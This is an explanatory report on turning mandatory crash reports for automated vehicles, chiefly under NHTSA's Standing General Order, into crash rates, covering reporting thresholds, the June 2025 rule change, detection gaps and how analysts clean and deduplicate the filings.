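# Estimating risk rates from mandatory incident reports for automated systems

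## What does it take to turn incident reports into a risk rate?

A mandatory incident reporting regime legally requires certain organisations to report certain harmful events to a public authority, usually on a set form and by a deadline. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have long had such rules, and regulators have begun to apply them to automated systems, most thoroughly to automated vehicles in the United States. The reports form a list of events. A risk rate is the number of events per unit of activity, such as crashes per million miles driven. People need a rate to tell whether an automated car has become safer since last year or crashes less often than a human driver. Most of the work in turning the list into a rate is finding information that the reports do not contain.

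### Mandatory, voluntary and news-based records

A mandatory regime legally requires companies to report certain events, while a voluntary scheme lets anyone report but does not require it. Two public collections of harms involving AI, the AI Incident Database (AIID) and AIAAIC, are voluntary. Both accept submissions from anyone and offer no incentive to submit, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025).

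The AIID is in effect a news-based database too, since most of what volunteers send it is press coverage. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is built entirely from news, using language models to sort clusters of articles from a news platform into incidents, hazards and irrelevant material. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found 1,460 incidents in the AIID and 9,218 in the AIM. They explain that an event is included only if somebody notices the harm, recognises that an AI system played a part in it, keeps a record and passes it on. The report must then reach the database and be judged in scope. Sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking consumers are more likely to make it through all these steps than slow or diffuse harms. The AIM can also count one event twice, because it groups articles within a four-day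 window and coverage often continues for months.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a news-based record, the AI Incident Database (AIID), with a mandatory one. California requires companies that test automated vehicles on public roads to report every collision within ten days. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the state received up to 22 collision reports a month, while the AIID gained between zero and four automated-vehicle incidents a month. The two series were only weakly correlated (0.123, where 1 would be a perfect correlation), and shifting one against the other by up to six months to allow for slow reporting did little to improve the match. Some of the mismatch may arise because the AIID also includes incidents from other states and crashes of Teslas under human supervision. Even so, the news-based series gave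 almost no indication of when collisions in California rose or fell.

A legal duty to report does not guarantee a complete record. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points to evidence of low compliance with the duty to report adverse reactions to vaccines. Regulators can also combine mandatory and voluntary reporting, as European aviation law does while protecting the person who reports (*Beyond Predictable Paths*, 2026). Mandatory reporting is attractive because it can draw on companies' records of their own systems' failures, which are far fuller than any outsider's. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the existing AI databases contain only what somebody published or chose to submit.

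### The Standing General Order

The mandatory regime with the most data and the most published analysis is the Standing General Order (SGO) of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. NHTSA issued it in 2021 and has amended it three times, most recently in 2025. It applies only to the vehicle makers, makers of driving-automation equipment, and operators of automated fleets that it names, 106 companies according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). Each must report to NHTSA when it learns of a sufficiently serious crash on a public road if the automation was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash or during it. Even an unverified allegation of such a crash triggers this duty. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with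 a ceiling of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The order's purpose is to help NHTSA find and investigate safety defects and, where necessary, get the vehicles repaired or off the road. NHTSA did not design it to produce crash rates, and it does not require companies to report how far their vehicles drive.

The order covers both Level 2 systems and automated driving systems (ADS), its term for Levels 3 to 5. These levels come from a scale by the standards body SAE International, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (a system that can drive anywhere). A Level 2 system steers and controls speed at the same time, but a human driver must keep supervising. Millions of privately owned cars have one. A Level 4 system does all the driving within set limits, such as a particular city or kind of weather, and needs no human ready to take over. Waymo's robotaxis are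 the main example.

A crash rate computed from these reports depends partly on how much the company knows about its crashes. A robotaxi operator runs its own fleet, and the cars' sensors usually record a crash in detail. The maker of a Level 2 car may hear of a crash only if the owner reports it, and the owner may not mention that the system was on. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page where the agency publishes the data, therefore warns that a manufacturer with good telemetry (data that the car transmits by itself) may report more crashes than one without it, simply because it finds out about more of them.

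### The terms

The following definitions hold throughout. The examples are invented and mostly concern a single robotaxi fleet.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Numerator | The number of events counted in a rate | 10 crashes with an airbag deployment |
| Denominator, or exposure | The amount of activity in which the events could have happened | 5 million miles of driving |
| Reporting threshold | The rule that decides which events a company must report | Any crash in which an airbag deploys |
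| Reporting probability | The share of events of a given kind that end up in the reports | Car owners tell the maker about 3 crashes in 10, so 0.3 |
| Rate | The numerator divided by the denominator | 10 crashes in 5 million miles, or 2 per million miles |
| Rate ratio | One rate divided by another | 2 per million for the fleet against 4 for human drivers gives 0.5, or 50% lower |
| Confidence interval | The range of true rates that fit the data once chance is allowed for, usually at the 95% level | 10 crashes in 5 million miles fit true rates from about 1.0 to 3.7 per million |

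The 95% means that, over many repetitions, about 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true rate. The interval accounts only for random variation, so if the company missed half of its crashes, the true rate may lie well outside it.

### The basic relation

Three quantities stand behind any number of reports:

expected reports = true event rate × exposure × reporting probability

The true event rate is how often the system has events of the kind in question, per mile or other unit of exposure. The number of reports is "expected" because the actual number varies by chance. A fleet that averages 20 reports a year will produce between 12 and 29 in about 19 years out of 20, even if nothing about the fleet changes. The relation also assumes one report per event. Raw filings include duplicates, which have to be merged first.

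If one wants to count all crashes, however slight, the reporting probability depends on the reporting threshold. It is the share of crashes serious enough to be reportable, multiplied by the share of those that the company finds out about and reports.

Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles in a year and has 80 crashes of any kind, or 8 per million miles. Half of them meet the reporting threshold, and the company learns of half of those, so the regulator receives 20 reports. The next year it receives 40. Each of the changes below would by itself produce that increase.

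| What changed | Million miles | Crashes per million miles | Share above threshold | Share of those detected | Reports | Reports per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 10 | 8 | 50% | 50% | 20 | 2 |
| More driving | 20 | 8 | 50% | 50% | 40 | 2 |
| Lower threshold | 10 | 8 | 100% | 50% | 40 | 4 |
| Better detection | 10 | 8 | 50% | 100% | 40 | 4 |
| More dangerous system | 10 | 16 | 50% | 50% | 40 | 4 |

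The fleet has become more dangerous only in the last row, and a regulator who sees only the 40 reports cannot tell which row applies. The changes can also partly offset each other. If the fleet drove four times as far and became twice as safe per mile, the number of reports would still double.

In the final column, dividing reports by miles identifies the case in which the fleet only drove more, because the reported rate stays at 2. The rate is 4 for a lower reporting threshold, better detection and a more dangerous system, so it can't distinguish between them. Reports divided by exposure equal the true event rate multiplied by the probability that an event is reported, and mileage data can't separate those two factors. Separating them requires knowing how the reporting rule works and how the company learns about its crashes.

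### What the reports are for

How much of this matters depends on whether the incident reports are used to detect a defect early, to follow one system over time, or to compare a system with other systems or with people.

Incident reports can provide early warning without a measure of exposure such as miles driven. One report of a car that failed to stop for a pedestrian can justify an investigation, whether the fleet has driven a thousand miles or a hundred million. NHTSA describes the SGO as an "early-warning mechanism" and says it did not design the programme to support comparison scorecards. Detection is weakest in the Level 2 data, but NHTSA says those reports have still informed numerous investigations. For early warning, reports have to arrive quickly, describe the crash well enough to show what went wrong, and include most of the serious cases. Exposure becomes useful later, when the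 agency has to judge how urgent a defect is, and it can request mileage during an investigation.

Comparing one system's risk over time requires a denominator, but the reporting probability only has to stay the same. If a company reports 40% of its crashes in both years, the 40% cancels when one year's rate is divided by the other's, so the rate ratio is correct even though both rates are too low. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this cancellation when they argue that trends in AI incidents can be more trustworthy than absolute figures.

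In their own calculation for automated vehicles, they count 537 ADS crashes in the SGO data for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, an increase of 90%. They use industry totals and Waymo's public milestones to estimate that the vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. On those figures, the rate fell by more than 40%, from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. Allowing for errors of roughly 10% in the crash counts and 50% in the mileage, they estimate a 91% probability that exposure grew while harm per mile fell.

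The 10% is too small. The third amendment to the SGO, which took effect in June 2025, removed the duty to report some minor crashes. This changed the reporting probability, and the calculation doesn't adjust for it. If the true crash rate had stayed constant, the new threshold would have had to remove roughly two thirds to four fifths of the filings from mid-June onwards to produce a fall this large, depending on how much of the year's driving came after that date. That is a large share, but the yearly totals are not enough to rule it out. The mileage estimate is also rough, though only a very large error in it could reverse the direction of the trend.

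California's data point in the same direction, but more weakly. Abraham and colleagues found that the number of incidents stayed essentially flat between December 2020 and November 2024 while the rate per million miles drifted down. They attribute the incidents to growing deployment rather than growing risk. Chance could explain a decline this small (the p-value was 0.274, and the usual threshold is 0.05), so the data are consistent with an improvement but do not establish one. They are also right more generally that incident counts alone cannot distinguish more risk per vehicle from more vehicles.

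Comparing different systems is the most demanding use, because the reporting probability no longer cancels. Suppose company A reports 4 crashes per million miles and company B reports 2. If A detects all of its crashes and B only 40%, the true rates are 4 and 5, so B is more dangerous despite having half the reported rate. A fair comparison needs exposure data for both systems, the same kind of event, comparable driving, and reporting probabilities that are either similar or known well enough to correct for. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) treat exposure as part of the question rather than a later correction, because a system that faces harder conditions has more opportunities to fail on every mile.

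Human drivers are the hardest comparison, because no company reports their crashes and they leave many unreported themselves. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, dealt with this by using the crash descriptions in the SGO data to select crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. It covered only Waymo's driverless cars because Waymo publishes its mileage. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities and years, a rate ratio of 0.32. Fewer than one in five of the Waymo crashes in the data met the police-report standard. On a rough calculation, a researcher who divided all the Waymo crashes by the same mileage would have got about seven per million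 miles and concluded that Waymo's cars crash more often than people do.

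## Which events must be reported, and what does the threshold leave out?

The Standing General Order sets a very low reporting threshold for automated driving systems, which is why the IIHS researchers could set aside more than four in five of Waymo's reported crashes. A robotaxi that scrapes a bollard at the kerb generates a report. The threshold for Level 2 cars is much higher, and NHTSA raised both thresholds in June 2025. Reported crash rates can therefore differ between two kinds of system, or between two years, even when the vehicles crash equally often.

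### How a crash becomes reportable

Under the order's third amendment, in effect since 16 June 2025, NHTSA defines a crash as a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, any damage, injury or death. The company's own vehicle doesn't have to touch anything. If a robotaxi brakes hard and two cars behind it collide, the robotaxi counts as involved if its braking contributed, or allegedly contributed, to the crash. Near misses don't count as crashes, and neither do bumps that cause no damage or injury. In 2026 NHTSA decided against collecting reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. The agency has kept the definition of a crash essentially unchanged since 2021. It wants the definition to be broad and to leave companies few judgement calls.

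At 60 miles per hour, a car covers half a mile in the 30-second window before a crash, so the reports include crashes in which a person had taken over well before the impact. They also include crashes in which the driver had just tried to switch the system on and it had not engaged. NHTSA's reasons for the long window are that handing over control takes time and that drivers can misunderstand whether they or the car are driving. The window is suitable for investigating defects, but it causes a small mismatch in a crash rate whose denominator covers only the miles the system drove, because the numerator still contains some crashes under human control.

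A company must report a crash once it has "notice" of it, which means information from any source and in any form, such as a signal from the car, a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a news story. An owner who writes that the driver assistance was on when the car hit a cyclist has given the manufacturer notice, even if the car's own data suggest otherwise. NHTSA relies on allegations because it wants to hear of crashes while the evidence is fresh. As a result, some reports may concern crashes in which the automation was off. First reports can also be incomplete. A company must pass on certain new information it receives, but NHTSA does not require it to search for it.

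What the company must report, and how fast, depends on the outcome of the crash. It has five calendar days from notice if any of the following happened:

- somebody died;
- somebody went to hospital for treatment;
- a vehicle struck a vulnerable road user;
- an airbag deployed;
- a vehicle had to be towed away (for ADS crashes only).

These criteria cover everyone in the crash, so an airbag that opens in the other car counts. A vulnerable road user is anyone who is not inside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels. This includes motorcyclists as well as pedestrians and cyclists.

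ADS companies must also report less serious crashes, by the 15th of the month after they receive notice. They must report a crash if they reasonably expect the property damage to exceed $1,000. If they expect less damage, they must report it only if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or an object. Makers of Level 2 systems don't have to file these monthly reports.

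The ADS rules mainly leave out minor crashes in which someone else runs into the automated car. The Level 2 rules leave out far more. The maker of a Level 2 car doesn't have to report a crash that damages the car beyond repair and requires a tow truck if no airbag opened, nobody went to hospital and no vehicle hit a vulnerable road user.

Crashes involving Tesla's Actually Smart Summon feature illustrate how many events can fall below the Level 2 threshold. The feature lets owners move their cars short distances with a phone app, in parking areas or on private property. When NHTSA closed an investigation into it in April 2026, it had reports of about 100 crashes, mainly at low speed and with minor damage, and none with injuries, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). When the investigation began in early 2025, Tesla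 had reported no Summon crashes under the SGO, according to Electrek, a news site that covers electric vehicles. That was not necessarily a violation, because minor damage alone does not make a Level 2 crash reportable, and many of these crashes probably happened off public roads.

### The break in June 2025

Before the third amendment, companies had to report every ADS crash, however slight. The table compares the old and new rules as described in NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, which the agency prepared for a review of the order's paperwork burden.

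| Outcome of the crash | ADS, before | ADS, now | Level 2, before | Level 2, now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or transport to hospital | 1 day | 5 days | 1 day | 5 days |
| Vulnerable road user involved (before) or struck (now) | 1 day | 5 days | 1 day | 5 days |
| Airbag deployment | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| Tow-away | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days | Not reportable |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 | Monthly | Monthly | Not reportable | Not reportable |
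| Only property damage, up to $1,000, and the automated vehicle crashed alone or struck something | Monthly | Monthly | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| Only property damage, up to $1,000, and another vehicle struck the automated one | Monthly | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |

The two new "not reportable" entries affect a yearly count, and the wording on vulnerable road users might too. A cyclist who rides into the back of a stopped robotaxi is involved in a crash but may not count as having been struck by a vehicle. The longer deadline for the most serious crashes doesn't affect the count.

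NHTSA introduced the limit on minor ADS crashes to filter out many of those in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated car. The limit goes further than that and also excludes minor crashes in which another driver hits a moving robotaxi from behind. After reading thousands of reports, the agency had concluded that those on minor "fender benders" seldom contained anything it could act on. It accepts that an automated car can contribute to a crash while stationary, but it still receives reports of the serious cases and can learn of others from consumer complaints and the press.

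This trade-off is reasonable for finding defects, and the remaining reports still lead to investigations. In May 2026 NHTSA opened one into the robotaxi company Avride after reviewing crash footage and the company's SGO reports from Texas. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a law firm's review of US vehicle regulation, quotes the agency's concerns about how Avride's cars change lanes and respond to vehicles and obstacles ahead. Such failures tend to make the automated car hit something, and those crashes must still be reported even when the damage is small.

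However, the amendment causes a break in a series of crash rates. A hypothetical robotaxi fleet, for example, might drive 10 million miles and have 60 crashes every year, always with the same mix of crashes.

| Crashes in a year | Number | Reportable under the old rule | Reportable under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting a five-day criterion | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Other crashes with damage above $1,000 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
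| Damage up to $1,000, fleet car alone or struck something | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Damage up to $1,000, another vehicle struck the fleet car | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Reports per million miles | | 6.0 | 4.0 |

The reported rate falls by a third although the fleet drives as before. Yearly figures make it harder to see that the rule change caused the fall, because it took effect in mid-2025. If the crashes are spread evenly over time, the fleet reports 60 in 2024, about 49 in 2025 and 40 in 2026. This looks like the effect of a safety programme that cuts crashes by 18% a year for two years. Monthly figures would show a single drop in June 2025.

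The simplest fix is to count only the more serious crashes, those that meet a five-day criterion. In the example, these 12 crashes give a constant rate of 1.2 per million miles. But the numerator is much smaller, so the rate is subject to more random variation. An analyst could instead remove the minor crashes from the older reports, but would have to guess which ones fell under $1,000, because that threshold did not affect reporting when the companies filed those reports.

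The $1,000 limit may also gradually raise the number of reported crashes. The amount is fixed, so as repairs become more expensive, more crashes of the same physical severity will exceed it. The company also has to estimate the cost soon after the crash, and two companies may estimate the same damage differently.

NHTSA archives the reports filed before 16 June 2025 and publishes later ones separately. Other changes on the same date also affect comparisons between the two sets. When several companies are responsible for the same vehicle, usually only one now has to report a crash, which reduces duplicate filings. NHTSA's charts also used to classify crashes by whether the vehicle was equipped with an ADS, but now classify them by which system was engaged. An ADS-equipped test vehicle that crashed with only its Level 2 functions on could therefore change category.

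### Why Level 2 and ADS counts cannot be compared

For the 2026 paperwork review, NHTSA estimated how many first reports it will receive in an average year under the current rules.

| Type of report | Reports a year | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| ADS, five-day | 2,810 | 67 |
| ADS, monthly | 2,615 | 67 |
| ADS, total | 5,425 | 67 |
| Level 2, five-day | 3,704 | 43 |

These forecasts were made to estimate how many hours companies will spend on forms, and they should not be used as the numerator of a rate. NHTSA says the Level 2 figure agrees with the number of reports it has been receiving under the new rules. The ADS figure is more than five times the 1,021 crashes that Mengesha and colleagues counted for 2025, so it presumably allows for much growth.

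Automated driving systems (ADS) have more reports in total than Level 2 systems only because nearly half of the ADS reports are monthly ones, for which Level 2 has no equivalent. The higher total is therefore not evidence that ADS cause more crashes. Without the monthly reports, ADS have 2,810 and Level 2 systems have 3,704. Even these figures are not directly comparable, because only the ADS figure includes tow-aways.

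Even if the same reporting criteria applied to Level 2 systems and driverless cars, their crash counts would still differ in large ways. Level 2 systems are far more common, so the two counts come from very different amounts of driving. A Level 2 crash also involves both the system and a supervising driver, while a driverless car has nobody at the wheel. The supervising driver may have prevented many other crashes by stepping in, or may have caused this one by not watching the road.

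Some reports are also in the wrong category. Under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes recorded an ADS as a Level 2 system or the reverse, and NHTSA is still working with them on corrections. If the company did not report the type of system, the crash goes into a third file and is left out of any count that uses only the other two.

### What a company can find out

NHTSA expects that robotaxi operators normally know of all their crashes. The maker of a Level 2 car learns of a crash automatically only if the car records that the system was on and transmits the record, and the manufacturer's software recognises the event as reportable. Otherwise, the manufacturer depends on hearing from an owner, a lawyer or a journalist.

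The probability that a crash is reported depends on the kind of crash as well as the manufacturer. Telemetry may alert a company to an airbag deployment almost at once, but NHTSA notes that the company may still not know whether anyone was hurt. A manufacturer may never learn that an ambulance took someone to hospital after a crash in which no airbag deployed.

Suppose that two manufacturers each have 100 reportable Level 2 crashes in a year, 60 of them with an airbag deployment. The first has good telemetry and detects 95% of the airbag crashes, or 57. It learns of about 20% of the other 40, or 8, from owners, so it reports 65 in total. The second relies entirely on owners, learns of about 20% of its crashes, and reports 20. The first manufacturer appears to have more than three times as many crashes. Restricting the comparison to airbag crashes, where the first manufacturer's data are best,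 widens the gap to 57 against 12. That restriction can still help in tracking one manufacturer over time, since a detection rate near 95% can't rise much.

The order doesn't require better telemetry, so a manufacturer that learns of fewer of its cars' crashes can report fewer and still comply fully. NHTSA partly offsets this by defining notice broadly and by checking police reports, news stories and consumer complaints for crashes that companies should have reported. These checks are most likely to catch crashes that attract attention, such as fatal ones. A fatal Level 2 crash is therefore probably much more likely to be reported than one with an airbag deployment and no injuries, although nobody has published a figure for either.

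### Late and incomplete reports

Good telemetry does not guarantee prompt reports. NHTSA (2025) opened an inquiry in August 2025 after finding numerous Tesla reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. Most of these reports had been due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Tesla had sent many of them in a single batch and others one after another. It told the agency that a problem with its data collection had caused the delays and that it had since fixed the problem.

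NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter sent to Tesla that October, shows in more detail what can go wrong with reporting. It lists about 120 reports that may have been late. According to NHTSA, Tesla had realised that some data sources meant to reveal reportable crashes were not doing so, and had begun to work through the backlog. The agency asked about breakdowns in database searches and in the flow of data from cars, about faulty communication modules in the cars, and whether any data remained unreviewed. It also asked how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits that its own data do not support, and why it had not reported a crash that killed four people and was described in a newspaper article.

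Tesla sent its first answers in November 2025 and asked NHTSA to keep the parts it had marked permanently confidential, including its account of how it identifies crashes. Further answers were due on 16 January 2026, according to NHTSA's published schedule of Tesla's deadlines (2026), so the inquiry was still open then. No finding or penalty appears to have become public since. Nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can say how many crashes the faults concealed, or whether Tesla has now reported them all.

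Late reports are easier to deal with than missing ones when calculating a rate, because the public data give both the month of the crash and the date of the report. Sorting by report date would make Tesla's batch of late reports look like a sudden rise in crashes, and sorting by crash month avoids this. The most recent months will still show too few crashes until the late reports arrive, so a calculation made in early 2025 would have missed crashes that the same calculation would include a year later.

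NHTSA penalised Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors, for leaving information out of its crash reports. On 2 October 2023 one of Cruise's driverless cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet before it stopped. According to NHTSA, two of Cruise's reports on the crash did not mention the dragging. Under a consent order with NHTSA, Cruise had to pay $1.5 million. The company had also reviewed its earlier reports and added missing details to four of them. Omissions like these don't affect the total number of crashes, but they can distort counts by severity or by what the automated system did.

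### California's lower threshold

California has required companies to report test vehicle collisions regardless of the amount of damage. If a delivery van does $300 of damage to a stopped test car in San Francisco, the crash must be reported to the state. Since June 2025, it has not had to be reported to the federal government unless it meets one of the five-day criteria. California's records could therefore help measure the resulting break in the federal data. An analyst could take one company's California collisions from before and after the amendment and estimate the share that the new federal rule excludes. The estimate would apply only to that company's driving in California, and the analyst would have to judge repair costs from the descriptions.

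If a reporting duty applies only to testing, crashes can drop out of the record when a company moves its cars into commercial service, even though the driving continues or increases.

On 28 April 2026, the California DMV announced new regulations that open the state to heavy automated trucks (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The regulations also expand reporting on collisions, system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. The mileage reports are valuable for estimating rates because the federal order does not require them. The California Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements for robotaxi companies are unchanged, as Inside Global Tech notes. Expanding collision reporting can break a data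 series just as reducing it can, so collisions reported under the new rules should not simply be added to the earlier series.

### The planned permanent rule

The third amendment, issued in April 2025, keeps the SGO in force until April 2028 unless NHTSA extends or replaces it. The agency plans to replace it with a permanent regulation, listed as RIN 2127-AM63 in the government's list of planned rules. When the order was still due to expire in April 2026, the law firm Honigman reported on the plan, and NHTSA said it would consider widening the range of reportable incidents and requiring companies to report their fleet size and mileage.

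NHTSA had not published a proposal for the permanent regulation by the middle of 2026. In May it still described the regulation as planned, and Covington's review of the first half of 2026 does not list it among the agency's proposals. NHTSA has also become less encouraging about mileage. In its May notice, it declined to add vehicle miles travelled to the existing order, saying this would change the programme's focus and add to companies' work. That decision applies only to the existing order, so the permanent regulation could still require mileage.

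NHTSA has also said that it will reconsider the 30-second window when it writes the regulation, and it acknowledges that a significant change could make new reports hard to compare with old ones. A permanent rule could therefore cause a second break in the crash counts even as it supplies the missing denominator. To prevent that, NHTSA could have companies mark, for a year or so, which of their crashes would have been reportable under the old criteria.

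## How do raw filings become a count of comparable events?

The federal crash file has one row per filing, and a single crash can have several. It also contains events that hardly belong in a crash rate, such as a robotaxi driving over a small piece of debris. Before dividing the count by anything, an analyst has to:

1. merge updates and duplicate filings;
2. drop events off public roads;
3. drop crashes in which the automation was not driving;
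4. drop events that were not really crashes;
5. separate driverless operation from driving with a human supervisor.

Each step involves a judgement, and careful analysts end up with different counts for the same vehicles and years.

### Two cleaning funnels

For their comparison of Waymo with human drivers, Teoh and colleagues started from all ADS reports for July 2021 to December 2024.

| Step | Removed | Left |
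|---|---|---|
| Records in the federal file | | 1,692 |
| Merge updates and duplicate filings | 715 | 977 |
| Drop events off public roads (88), non-crashes (76) and crashes with the automation not driving (107) | 239 | 738 |
| Drop events with an incomplete narrative | 2 | 736 |

The three reasons in the third row add up to more than 239 because some events met more than one of them.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a later release that runs to August 2026 and applied some of the filters before merging.

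| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Filings in the federal files | | 3,773 |
| Keep only the latest version of each report | 437 | 3,336 |
| Drop filings that do not confirm the ADS was engaged | 83 | 3,253 |
| Drop filings from parking lots | 222 | 3,031 |
| Merge filings about the same incident | 363 | 2,668 |
| Drop non-crashes, private property and ADS not engaged, judging by the narrative | 218 | 2,450 |

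For 2021 to 2024 alone, Jang counts 828 crashes and Teoh and colleagues count 736, although Jang set out to apply the same exclusions. Over the same mileage, the larger count would give a rate 12.5% higher. Part of the gap probably comes from reports that arrived late. Yearly totals in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) show that NHTSA staff counted 1,003 crashes in those years for light vehicles alone, more than the 977 that Teoh and colleagues had before any exclusions. The treatment of unclear cases also matters, because Jang drops an event only if the narrative clearly fails a test, so crashes with vague narratives stay in the count.

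### Merging filings

Merging reports of the same crash removes more rows than any other step, but analysts disagree about it least. NHTSA gives each report a Report ID, which stays the same when the company files an update, and adds a Same Incident ID to link different reports of one crash. The Same Incident ID can be missing or wrong if the company entered the vehicle's identification number incorrectly. After using it to merge reports, Jang found only five duplicate pairs left among nearly 2,700 incidents. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reduced 2,295 rows to 1,520 incidents for July 2021 to June 2025, and NHTSA's staff found 1,493 for the same period.

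Removing duplicates by Report ID alone misses those filed by different companies. General Motors and Cruise both had to report Cruise's crashes, and both Waymo and Transdev, the contractor that employed its test drivers, reported crashes in supervised driving. Jang counts 149 Cruise and 139 Waymo incidents of this kind. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman, 2025) uses only the Report ID, which reduced 2,703 rows to 2,380 but would leave these crashes in twice. Because the paper studies crash patterns, the main effect is to give Cruise too much weight. In a comparison of crash rates, the same method would roughly double Cruise's rate and leave Waymo's driverless rate unchanged.

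Duplicate filings often contain different information, so the choice of which one to keep can change a crash's recorded severity or whether it stays in the count. Jang's early filters keep an incident if any of its filings passes them. If an analyst instead merges first and keeps one record per crash, the crash stays in the count only if that record passes.

The analyst also has to decide whether to count crashes or vehicles, and should use the same unit as the comparison figure. Twice in the spring of 2023, for example, two Cruise cars sideswiped each other. Each collision was one crash but involved two automated vehicles.

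### Roads, engagement and real crashes

Police crash data usually leave out crashes on private property, so a comparison with human drivers requires dropping crashes in places such as parking garages and hotel driveways. Li and colleagues, who were predicting injury severity and needed no human comparison, kept 98 parking-lot crashes, nearly 7% of their sample. Robotaxis pick up passengers in parking lots, and if the published mileage includes that driving, removing the crashes but not the miles makes the crash rate too low.

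The form does not show whether the automation was driving at impact, because its engagement field uses the order's 30-second window, according to the data dictionary, NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025). Analysts therefore turn to the narratives. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) quotes one in which an automated car stops in a parking lot for a reversing vehicle. The safety driver takes over and backs away, but the other vehicle keeps coming and hits the car.

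Teoh and colleagues still count a crash as automated if the human took over only to avoid an imminent collision. Otherwise, the system's mistake would go uncounted whenever a safety driver grabbed the wheel half a second before impact. Jang asks whether the system was engaged at impact, which tends to exclude such crashes. The choice affects trends because safety drivers have become rare. In Wiacek's data on light vehicles, a safety driver had deliberately switched the system off before impact in 28% of crashes in 2021 but only 3% in 2025. Excluding these crashes would lower the early rates far more than the recent ones and could hide an improvement.

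People can also drive the cars remotely. At least two Tesla robotaxi crashes in Austin since July 2025 apparently happened under remote control, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The ADS reports include these crashes even though a human was steering.

Teoh and colleagues judged that 7.8% of their incidents were not crashes, including cases in which a parking gate arm came down on the car. Jang's figure is 1.4%. Some of the difference is expected because Jang had already removed parking lots, where many gate arms are, and NHTSA's higher threshold since June 2025 excludes some trivial events. But Jang's definition of a non-crash is also narrower, and some cases are hard to classify under any definition. Espeland quotes a report of debris that lodged in a wheel well and caught fire. Driving over debris is not usually a crash, but a car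 fire is not a trivial event. These decisions matter most for the rate of single-vehicle crashes.

### A "driverless" filter that selects one company

Waymo publishes mileage only for driverless operation, so a Waymo crash rate must exclude crashes with a safety driver. Combining crashes with and without a safety driver would also distort trends, because in Wiacek's data the share of light-vehicle crashes with no safety driver rose from 5% in 2021 to 89% in 2025.

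Filings can be filtered by the field for the type of driver or operator. Its options include "None", if no individual is responsible for any part of the driving, and "Remote", if someone outside the vehicle can drive it, take over or assist. Waymo enters "None" for its driverless cars, while Cruise entered "Remote". Waymo also has remote staff who assist its cars, so the difference may come more from how the companies read the form than from how they operate.

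Selecting only "None" for 2021 to 2024 gives Jang 456 crashes, of which 455 are Waymo's. Adding "Remote" gives 576, including 121 from other companies. The strict filter is adequate for a study of Waymo alone, but in an industry-wide rate it would remove Cruise's crashes from the numerator while leaving its driverless miles in the denominator. The broader filter may include crashes in which a remote human was driving. Jang reports results under both definitions, which is safest until the form distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance.

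### Why a tow-away means something different for a fleet

A tow after a crash is usually a sign of serious damage, because private owners rarely pay for one if they can drive home. Robotaxi operators may also need a tow after a minor bump, which can knock a sensor out of alignment and leave the car unable to drive itself, even if a person could still drive it.

Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which only the other party's was. If damage explained the tows, the other party's vehicle should be towed more often, since the automated vehicle is usually the one hit, often while stopped.

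The definition of a tow-away therefore greatly affects any count of serious crashes. The table shows how many of Jang's 2,450 crashes count as serious under three definitions of a tow-away. Each count also includes crashes with an airbag deployment or at least a minor injury.

| Tows that qualify a crash as serious | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any vehicle | 1,052 | 42.9% |
| Only the other party's vehicle | 384 | 15.7% |
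| None | 319 | 13.0% |

Towing also seems to have become more common over time. If any tow makes a crash serious, 29% of the crashes from 2021 to 2024 qualify, compared with 50% of those from 2025 and 2026. The share barely changes, from 14% to 16%, if only tows of the other party's vehicle count. The higher reporting threshold since June 2025 should have raised both shares in similar proportion, so it is likelier that fleets now have their own cars towed more often after a crash, or record it more often.

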